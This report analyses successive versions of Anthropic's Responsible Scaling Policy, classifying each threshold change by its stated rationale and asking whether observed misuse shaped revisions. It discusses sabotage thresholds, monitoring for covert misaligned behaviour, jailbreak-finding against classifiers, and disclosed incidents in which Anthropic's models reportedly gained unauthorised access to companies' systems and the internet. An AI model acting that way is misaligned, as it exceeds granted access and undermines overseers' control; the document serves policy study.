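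| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic | 155 |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic | 167 |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic | 194 |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic | 237 |
| OpenAI, rewrite announced | 18 August 2026 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic | 278 |

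## Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025

Anthropic published four versions of its policy in this period. The first shows what kind of evidence the company started from, and the other three are revisions.

### The first thresholds and their evidence

Version 1.0 of the policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A model would reach the ASL-3 level if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause such a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

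The evidence for the misuse threshold came from red-teaming. Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 could provide information related to catastrophic misuse, some of it hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much real risk. Anthropic thought these results suggested that the next generation of models might qualify as ASL-3. It did not mention any user who had asked for such information. It also set the threshold before finishing its threat models, which it was still working out with biosecurity experts, and it acknowledged fundamental disagreements about which ones were right.

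The replication threshold was more exact. Anthropic consulted ARC Evals, which later became METR, and listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. They included writing a worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly secured machines and building a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Several of the tasks resemble real crimes, but Anthropic presented them as exercises and cited no real cases. A model similar to Claude 2 had scored below ASL-3 in earlier tests of both biology and autonomy.

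Anthropic also guessed at what ASL-4 might involve. One possible criterion was that AI had become the primary source of national security risk in a major area, so that security professionals who talked about cyberattacks would mainly mean attacks involving AI. This is the only criterion proposed in any of the four versions that a record of real attacks could have settled. Anthropic called these ideas speculative and dropped them in version 2.0, which left the ASL-4 thresholds undefined. Because the criterion was never in force, dropping it does not count as a change.

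### The review of the first year

When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic also reported how well it had followed version 1.0. Besides finishing one set of evaluations three days late, it had fallen short in three ways:

- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step.
- Staff had replaced the sample autonomy tasks with new ones, although one could read the policy as requiring a formal update first.
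- The evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for.

The missing techniques matter more than the three days, because a test without them can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and the risk from all four shortfalls to be minimal. However, it was assessing its own conduct, and it published no figures that would let an outsider check the judgment. Version 2.0 added a plan for a third party to review the company's procedural compliance about once a year.

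The review is useful evidence about how the policy operated, partly because it was embarrassing to publish. But it only checked whether staff had followed the rules. Because it did not compare the policy's threat models with what Claude's users had been doing, it could not have shown that a threat model was wrong.

Anthropic's lessons from the review were that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. In the announcement of version 2.0, also posted on a forum as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company attributed the update to its experience implementing the policy and to risk management in other high-consequence industries. These lessons could explain looser rules for tests and safeguards, but not why a threshold should cover one weapon or attacker but not another. Experience of running the policy therefore counts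 as a reason only for changes on the separate list.

### Weapons and cyberattacks in version 2.0

The misuse threshold in version 1.0 covered any route to catastrophe. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for CBRN weapons and specified the attacker as a person or group with a basic technical background. To decide whether a model had reached the threshold, the company would compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It would assume that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

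Anthropic gave two reasons for requiring stronger safeguards at this point. The capability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Both are claims about threats, and Anthropic cited no case or test result to support either. Anthropic also keeps a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities, but it treats the list as sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether misuse influenced it.

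By contrast, version 2.0 set no threshold for cyber operations. Version 1.0 had required red-teaming of an ASL-3 model to cover cybersecurity as well as CBRN risks. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that Anthropic had also set a specific ASL-3 boundary for cyber capabilities in its model card for Claude 3. In version 2.0, cyber operations were the only entry on a list of capabilities that needed more investigation. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run tests before or after release, and consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

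Anthropic left this change out of its changelog but explained it in the main text. It wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar capabilities. This explanation belongs under reasoning about threats because the uncertainty is about where danger begins and who benefits, rather than about a test.

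OpenAI had already found that hackers gained little from its models. Anthropic could have cited this finding to support its decision to postpone a cyber threshold, but it did not. This omission suggests that the company wasn't simply avoiding inconvenient evidence.

In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to include. Version 1.0 had no persuasion threshold either. The footnote remained in version 2.2, which came three weeks after Anthropic published a report on an influence service run with Claude. Version 2.2 was a narrow amendment on a different subject, so the unchanged footnote is only weak evidence that Anthropic thought the case irrelevant.

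### Replication and AI research

Version 2.0 turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, defined as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would no longer trigger the ASL-3 safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. It aimed to have the ASL-3 security measures in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

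Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". It cited no experiment or event as the reason for the change, so its explanation rests on reasoning about threats.

The new view differed little from Anthropic's earlier one. In version 1.0, Anthropic had already written that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive in the real world by itself, and that the main danger was someone stealing it and using it as a weapon. IAPS had also criticised the pass mark for autonomy, because it is hard to say how much risk to society corresponds to passing half of a set of tasks. Still, the change made the policy less strict, because a promise to have safeguards ready became an aim. Anthropic also did not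 show readers what its revised judgment was based on.

The threshold for automated AI research was new. A model would reach it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerating AI progress, which Anthropic measured in effective compute. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35 times a year from 2018 to early 2024, the product of yearly gains from more computing power for training leading models (4.2 times), better algorithms (2.8 times) and improvements after training (3 times). Dramatic acceleration meant two years of such growth in one, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

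These figures help locate the threshold, although the last factor was an informal estimate. They do not explain why Anthropic wanted a threshold for AI research. Anthropic argued that models that reached it could cause rapid and unpredictable advances, possibly faster than the company could evaluate the risks, and might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. This is again reasoning about threats. Version 1.0 had included a similar capability among its guesses about ASL-4, but the concern there was that a malicious AI programme might get hold of the model. In version 2.0, the danger was rapid progress itself, even without an attacker.

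### Theft and distillation

Anthropic said another change in version 2.0 clarified which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. These included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The requirement did not cover about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or states that specifically target Anthropic.

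This change narrowed Anthropic's commitment rather than just clarifying it. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised that even advanced attackers such as states could not steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense. The new standard no longer covered a state that singled out the company. Anthropic argued that the excluded groups would gain little from the model and that further testing should confirm this. This argument counts as reasoning about threats because Anthropic was predicting a test result, not reporting one.

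Version 2.0 also removed a commitment on distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs to copy some of its abilities without stealing the weights. Version 1.0 had included monitoring for large-scale distillation in the security measures for ASL-2, the level of all Anthropic's models at the time. Anthropic dropped the requirement because models kept under ASL-2 safeguards had not reached potentially harmful thresholds, though it remained concerned about distillation of more capable models. If a model can't do much harm, a copy of it presumably can't either. This argument depends on the evaluations being right, but Anthropic did not cite a specific result, so the change counts as reasoning about threats. Anthropic did not discuss whether anyone had tried to distil Claude.

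### Tests and safeguards

The other changes in version 2.0 belong on the separate list. The largest changed how Anthropic decides whether a model is safe enough for its current safeguards. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance. If a model passed enough of them, Anthropic had to pause training unless the next level's security measures were ready. If Anthropic then found a test too cautious, it had to design a new one and update the policy, with board approval, before training could continue.

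Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case, a written argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. The argument had to cover the relevant threat models, the test results, whether the tests brought out the model's full ability, and how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If the company couldn't make the case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

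Anthropic explained that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The first reason concerns the limits of evaluation, and the second comes from running the policy. Its reasons for dropping the sixfold buffer and the rule that tied elicitation to 1 per cent of a model's training compute fall into the same two categories.

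An affirmative case can use better evidence than a fixed test, which can become outdated. But anyone can see whether a model passed a fixed test, while the company that wants to release the model judges whether its own affirmative case is good enough.

Anthropic loosened the ASL-3 safeguards in a similar way, specifying the result they had to achieve rather than the measures themselves. It wanted to adapt the measures as its understanding improved, which matches the review's lesson about flexibility. It also allowed different safeguards for trusted users, introduced formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and expanded internal oversight. Anthropic did not mention past misuse when explaining any of these changes.

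### Version 2.1: state weapons programmes

In version 2.1, Anthropic labelled the existing novice threshold CBRN-3 and added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. In an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic defined a CBRN-4 model as one that enables people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

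Anthropic had promised in version 2.0 to define further thresholds, which helps explain why it added one, but not why it chose state programmes or drew the line at moderate resources. The changelog gives the update's general purpose, which was to clarify which thresholds need more than ASL-3 protection, but no reason for adding this threshold.

The same is true of the split in the threshold for AI research. The ability to automate an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and the ability to accelerate progress dramatically became AI R&D-5. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected both abilities to require protection against theft by states, especially dramatic acceleration. In version 2.1, it kept that requirement for AI R&D-5 but asked only for ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4, together with an affirmative case about misaligned goals. It did not explain why the weaker security was enough.

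Version 2.1 also ended the commitment to define the next level's evaluations before developing models at the current one. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the old rule would add needless complexity. It promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change concerns how the policy is maintained, so it goes on the separate list. Because Anthropic described no difficulty that its staff had met, the change is classified as reasoning about threats, though it fits that category only loosely.

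### Version 2.2: insiders

Before May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as employees working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, state-compromised or not.

Anthropic used "sophisticated" to describe an insider's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider had lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. The standard therefore still covered basic insiders, who had neither and would first have to get into those systems, but it did not cover sophisticated ones.

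For CBRN-3, Anthropic relied on its argument that people are more likely to get an unprotected model through a universal jailbreak than by stealing one. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. For AI R&D-4, the danger was mostly that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

If theft hardly matters to the threat from AI research, it is unclear why Anthropic still required ASL-3 security, a standard for preventing theft, at AI R&D-4. The argument about weapons is stronger, but if a thief might publish the weights, the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the size of the harm. The changelog contains only reasoning. Anthropic could have supported it with evidence about how often insiders steal from technology companies or how often people jailbreak models.

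### Activating the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. It made this decision under the policy and changed no threshold, so the activation isn't part of the count.

Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because its evaluations could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the policy did not require it to. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had anticipated a long period in which it would apply the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction, even though it could not show that its models were close to a threshold. The activation was not a change to the policy,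 but if it had been, it would count under evaluation.

The rule does not require misuse to have occurred, which makes sense for biological weapons. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have excluded more insiders because it would soon have to meet the standard. Anthropic did not give that reason, so this report still classifies the change as based on reasoning about threats.

### Looking for misuse in the full texts

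Anthropic's changelog entries for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 mention no observed misuse. The policies themselves might mention some, most likely in the passages on threat models and monitoring.

To make an affirmative case, Anthropic must show that it has mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models", including the actors, their routes of attack and the abilities they lack. Past misuse would be natural evidence of which threats are likely, but the policy contains no instruction to consult it, and the passage gives no example of an attacker who had used a model.

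Under the monitoring requirement for ASL-3 models, Anthropic must specify in advance what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and then review the system's performance. Suggested methods include studying responses to jailbreak bounties and analysing past activity. Such a review could reveal misuse, but its purpose is to check the safeguards, and the passage does not connect any such finding to the thresholds.

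For security, Anthropic refers to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that hackers have used in real intrusions. This is the clearest reference to real-world evidence in any of the four versions. However, the catalogue covers intrusions at companies rather than misuse of AI models, and Anthropic cites it to guide its security staff, not to explain a change to the policy.

The safeguard plans that Anthropic published with version 2.0 mention its intentions to test classifiers against real-world scenarios and share threat intelligence with partners. In version 1.0, Anthropic had also promised that at ASL-3 it would exchange information about national security threats with other developers, but the ASL-3 requirements in version 2.0 do not include this commitment.

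The full texts are therefore consistent with the changelog. They include preparations for misuse in several places, but they do not name a case that had already happened. Of the nine changes on the main list, Anthropic supported seven with reasoning about threats and gave no reason for the other two. The table leaves out the longer evaluation interval, which is already classified under experience of running the policy.

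| Version | Change | Stated reason | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main list** | | | |
| 2.0 | General misuse threshold narrowed to novices and CBRN weapons | More people could cause such harm, and defences might not keep up | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | Cyber operations left without a threshold | Right threshold unclear; defenders may benefit too | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | Replication threshold turned into a checkpoint | These capabilities do not call for ASL-3 | Reasoning about threats |
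| 2.0 | Threshold for AI research added | Progress could outpace the evaluation of risks | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | States that target Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 security | They would gain little from the model | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 commitment on distillation dropped | ASL-2 models are below harmful thresholds | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.1 | Threshold for state CBRN programmes added | Clarification only | No reason given |
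| 2.1 | AI research threshold split in two | Clarification only | No reason given |
| 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | The threat models do not depend on theft by insiders | Reasoning about threats |
| **Separate list** | | | |
| 2.0 | "ASL" redefined to mean safeguards only | More targeted safeguards | No reason given |
| 2.0 | Fixed tests replaced by an affirmative case | Fixed tests miss risks or are too cautious; the board cannot approve each new test | Evaluation; experience |
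| 2.0 | Sixfold buffer and 1 per cent elicitation rule dropped | Methods go out of date; the science is immature | Evaluation; experience |
| 2.0 | ASL-3 safeguards defined by their results | Need for flexibility | Experience |
| 2.0 | New rules for trusted users, reports and oversight | General purposes, such as a fuller picture of risk | No reason given |
| 2.1 | Weaker security expected at AI R&D-4 | None | No reason given |
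| 2.1 | Duty to define the next level's evaluations in advance dropped | Thresholds do not come in discrete levels | Reasoning about threats |

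## Anthropic's third policy, February 2026 onward

When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, it hoped its capability thresholds would influence other companies and governments as well as itself. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would add the required safeguards and use its evidence to argue that everyone else should do the same. By February 2026, it judged that this plan had only partly worked. Anthropic had built better classifiers at a reasonable cost to meet the ASL-3 standard, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks, and Anthropic rewrote the policy.

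### The case for a rewrite

Part of the problem was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", in which models came close to a threshold and its staff could not tell whether the models had crossed it. In biology, the models passed most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was high either. It added the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk weakened the case for asking competitors to do the same.

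Anthropic also wrote that governments had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had not yet made much progress at the federal level in the United States.

Anthropic also expected its higher requirements to be very hard for one company to meet. It illustrated this with a quotation from a RAND report, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". That description refers to the highest of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level in the new policy, even for its most dangerous capabilities, so the quotation supports the rewrite less well than it seems to.

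Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, society could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is a forecast about other companies, so it belongs under competition, politics or law.

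Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but point out that the old policy had a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic could therefore have responded to a reckless competitor without rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund still prefer the rewrite, because a company that relied on the clause would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. But they think Anthropic's argument commits it to campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

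### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued against waiting for the escape clause because he thought the old thresholds were already distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models.

The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross the thresholds for state weapons programmes or for dramatic acceleration of AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by states once a model did so. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time except pausing development, potentially for years, or deploying models only in very limited settings. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold would therefore have severely damaged the company, and he expected the public to gain little. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but he did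 not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

He had this kind of design flaw in mind when he put learning from mistakes ahead of politics. His remedy was to set ambitious but achievable goals and publish them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic can revise. He expected much of the pressure to meet them to come from embarrassment and annoyed managers. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether this would work as well as the threat of having to stop training.

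Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. The most serious misuse on the public record then was an Iranian group's research on industrial equipment, and Anthropic did not report the GTG-1002 espionage campaign until nine months later. Misuse as severe as GTG-1002 therefore cannot have started the rewrite, although it could have influenced the final list of risks. Neither Karnofsky nor the announcement mentioned any case of misuse.

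### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic did cite one experiment, which it supported to find out whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon. It described this as an extensive wet-lab trial, in which participants do physical work in a laboratory instead of answering questions about it. Karnofsky described a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns who gets the help being tested so that researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to that help.

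Anthropic did not give the number of participants, the tasks or the success rates in the announcement. It wrote only that the results "remain ambiguous", especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky wrote the same day that the results were forthcoming.

Without the figures, it is hard to know what "ambiguous" means here. The models might have helped with some tasks but not others, or there might have been too few participants to detect a modest effect. If an older model had clearly helped novices, a newer one would presumably help them at least as much, so the finding would still be useful. If the older model had made little difference, the trial would reveal little about its successors. Anthropic's explanation that the delay made the results less useful therefore makes most sense if the trial found a small effect or none.

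The trial counts as evaluation. It is closer to the threat model than a written test, since the novice in that model has to grow and handle a pathogen. But researchers recruited the participants, so the trial could not show whether any real user was trying to do this.

### Nuclear, radiological and cyber risks disappear

Anthropic's older thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but those in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also removed cyber operations, the only capability that version 2.0 had listed as needing more investigation. Williams and Freund noticed both omissions and found no explanation for either.

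The missing explanation for cyber operations is surprising because Anthropic had described the GTG-1002 campaign in detail 103 days earlier and attributed most of the tactical work to Claude.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to result in catastrophe. A footnote in the policy offers some indirect support, giving existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk. In version 1.0, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage had been enough. A radiological device that contaminated part of a city, or a very destructive cyberattack, could meet the old standard without meeting the new one. The explanation fits nuclear weapons less well. A nuclear war would be catastrophic by any definition, so Anthropic would have to believe, though it did not say so, that its models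 add little to what a weapons programme can already do.

Perhaps Anthropic moved these risks to other documents. It wrote that it wanted to focus the policy on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and referred readers to its Usage Policy for other concerns and to separate documents for legal obligations. The Usage Policy covers related matters. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the update that Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 seemed to clarify its position on weapons, deception and surveillance. This shows that Anthropic divides risks between several policies, but not that it removed cyber operations for that reason.

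Another possibility is that the old entry lapsed. Williams and Freund note that cyber operations were never a formal category, only a capability under active assessment. In 2024, Anthropic was unsure where to set a threshold and whether defenders would benefit as much as attackers. If it had not resolved those doubts by 2026, it may have preferred dropping the entry to keeping an unfinished promise. The documents confirm that the entry was informal, but not that this was Anthropic's motive.

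The espionage campaign could support either leaving cyberattacks out or setting a threshold for them, but Anthropic made neither argument. The group broke into only a handful of organisations and caused nothing close to a global catastrophe, which could justify leaving cyberattacks out. Someone who wanted a threshold could reply that a model had done most of the tactical work of a state's hackers, and that later models would do it better.

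Anthropic's chief executive was still concerned about cyberattacks in November 2026, nine months after the company removed cyber operations from its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) named them alongside biological weapons when he explained why a developer's safeguards against misuse matter.

Anthropic's general reasons for rewriting the policy don't explain either removal. One reason was the zone of ambiguity, but Anthropic's example of it was biology, which the policy kept. Another was that strict requirements are hard for one company to meet alone. That might explain a weaker commitment on cyberattacks, but Anthropic had never set strict requirements for them. Both removals therefore count as changes without a stated reason.

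### The new thresholds in version 3.0

Anthropic added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, so that the system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The table of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold", presumably because this test depends partly on how much people trust the system. "Usage" does not mean misuse here, and the threat does not require a malicious user.

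Anthropic justified the new threshold by reasoning about threats. It argued that the danger would first arise inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Evaluations may also have played a part. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The company had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and its decision depended more on subjective assessments than it liked. But Anthropic did not give this as its reason for the new threshold.

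Anthropic removed the old AI R&D-4 threshold and kept only the more demanding one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case about misalignment at the lower level. The zone of ambiguity could explain this change, since Anthropic's tests could not settle whether a model had reached AI R&D-4. Under the rule for general reasons, the change counts under evaluation.

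The remaining threshold now covers more subjects, including energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic extended it based on reasoning about threats, because it thought rapid progress in such fields could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. In practice, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

Anthropic replaced its threshold for state weapons programmes with one for "novel" chemical and biological weapons. The new example of an attacker was a moderately resourced team with expert backing, not necessarily working for a state. Anthropic gave no reason for the change.

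In the largest change, Anthropic turned its most demanding safeguards from commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to delay its own models if it had a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all of them could contain the risk. This could count as a change to safeguards, but it alters what every higher threshold requires, so it goes on the main list with the other doubtful cases.

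### Defining automated research

Anthropic reworded the automated research threshold within six weeks. According to Anthropic, readers had noticed that "compress two years of progress into one" could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity. The two differ because doubling the amount of research does not necessarily double the speed of progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) resolves the ambiguity by specifying that the doubling refers to the rate of progress, and it gives an example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective increase is ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that increase in one year. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts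 for much of the doubling.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic's models can also reach the threshold by being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. On its page of updates, Anthropic described the revision as minor and mentioned only the clearer definition of progress. In the changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" that better reflected its intent.

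The clearer definition fits best under experience of running the policy, because outside readers had identified a specific ambiguity. The fit is loose, since they found it before Anthropic's staff reported any difficulty in applying the rule. For the test about replacing researchers, Anthropic said only that the aim was to reflect its intent, which is too general to count as a reason.

In July, Anthropic changed the threshold again after discussion of a possible case in which AI progress stayed constant or slowed down, but would have been far slower without AI tools.

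Suppose again that progress has been ninefold a year. Growth in computing power then slows, so that progress without AI tools would be only threefold, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, this is double the rate without the tools, and it would have met the doubling condition in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In this example, that would be 81-fold (9 × 9) a year, so ninefold progress would fall far short.

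Anthropic argued that progress might stay steady if a slowdown from other causes kept offsetting AI's contribution. The threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. One could object that a company whose models provide half its progress already depends on them heavily, however fast it is moving. Anthropic might answer that the sabotage threshold covers that danger. In the changelog, Anthropic also says the self-improvement threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so the revision counts under both reasoning about threats and experience.

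*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a report on that model's abilities and risks), Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true. The policy allows for this because, since version 3.1, the doubling condition has covered progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

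Another revision may follow. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most capable models. The company did not expect that Claude could safely design future generations without meaningful human oversight. That concern arises from Anthropic's own research rather than from its customers' behavior.

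### The specialist a model can replace

Until May 2026, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help attackers make or obtain weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 and use them. In version 3.3, Anthropic changed both parts of this test.

The model must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team can complete the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. This requirement seems harder to meet than "significantly help", which might have included a model that only saved an expert team some time. But the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

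Anthropic's stated purpose was "to better track the threat model of concern". That alone does not count as a reason, because any company would want its threshold to match its threat model. Anthropic also added to the threshold a claim that scarce human expertise is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. A critic could dispute this by arguing that equipment, materials or practical skill are harder to obtain, so the new test for replacing a specialist counts as reasoning about threats. Anthropic gave no reason for the lower level of destruction.

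The third policy comes closest to field evidence in a footnote describing the well-funded team, where Anthropic says it is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Anthropic does not explain how it decided what was realistic.

The footnote mentions real attackers but cites no case of observed misuse. It is reasonable to suspect a connection to Anthropic's biology cases, because Anthropic discovered or banned the trained scientists in most of them in the same month as this revision. But Anthropic could have formed the same view by talking to biosecurity experts.

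Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate entries on the updated thresholds for weapons and for AI research. An explanation there could add to the reasons in the changelog but could not replace them, because the changelog is part of the policy that the board approved.

### Where evidence of misuse could enter

As part of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic has promised to keep using threat intelligence to track jailbreaks. An attacker who got past a classifier could therefore lead Anthropic to improve it, but the commitment does not require the company to reconsider which attackers or weapons its thresholds cover.

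Misuse can influence the company's decisions more directly through Risk Reports. Anthropic has promised to publish one every three to six months, assessing the risk from its models and explaining why it decided to proceed. It must describe how it decides which threat models to assess, and present its evaluation results and, where appropriate, "other evidence" about what its models can do and how they behave. A case like GTG-1002 could qualify, since it showed what Claude could do with a skilled team directing it. But the policy leaves that choice to Anthropic and does not mention misuse reports as an example.

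The August Risk Report begins with misaligned AI systems. Anthropic devotes more than 60 pages to that threat and makes eight claims, including about whether its models have strong covert capabilities and how well its monitoring would catch them. This part covers what Claude might do on its own initiative, so misuse by customers would not be its main evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

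The Frontier Safety Roadmap also has goals about misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September.

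Anthropic hoped this work would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers, but it measured success against people it had invited to attack its classifiers. A comparison with the methods of users it had banned would have been a useful additional check, particularly because some of the scientists in the biology cases had avoided restrictions by hiding their location or using a reseller. A better jailbreak finder would not necessarily catch either method.

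### Incidents with Anthropic's own agents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that the models had also reached the internet when they were not supposed to.

These would count as own-agent incidents, since no customer was using the models to cause harm. They are also relevant to the sabotage threshold, under which Anthropic considers whether its systems might act against the wishes of the people who rely on them.

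Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents gave it little reason to revise that threshold. The company told Congress in a letter that they were due to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced by thezvi. If that was right, the remedy was to set up the tests properly. Calvin adds that Anthropic later walked the letter back, which makes it harder to dismiss the incidents as a technical mistake.

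Version 3.4 took effect 22 days before the disclosure and was still the latest version in mid-November, three and a half months after it. Anthropic may have known about the incidents when it wrote version 3.4, but it did not mention them in the changelog. It may still cite them if it revises the policy to preserve human control.

### Changes and stated reasons

The third policy and its four revisions contain thirteen of the changes on the main list. Anthropic did not cite observed misuse or an incident involving its own AI agents for any of them. It justified four at least partly by reasoning about threats and gave no reason for six.

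| Version | Change | Stated reason | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main list** | | | |
| 3.0 | Safeguards at higher thresholds became industry recommendations | Ambiguous tests; politics; one company can hardly meet them alone | Evaluation; competition, politics or law |
| 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear weapons removed | None | No reason given |
| 3.0 | Cyber operations no longer listed for investigation | None | No reason given |
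| 3.0 | Sabotage threshold added | AI systems could manipulate their successors or safety evidence | Reasoning about threats |
| 3.0 | State weapons threshold replaced by one for novel weapons | None | No reason given |
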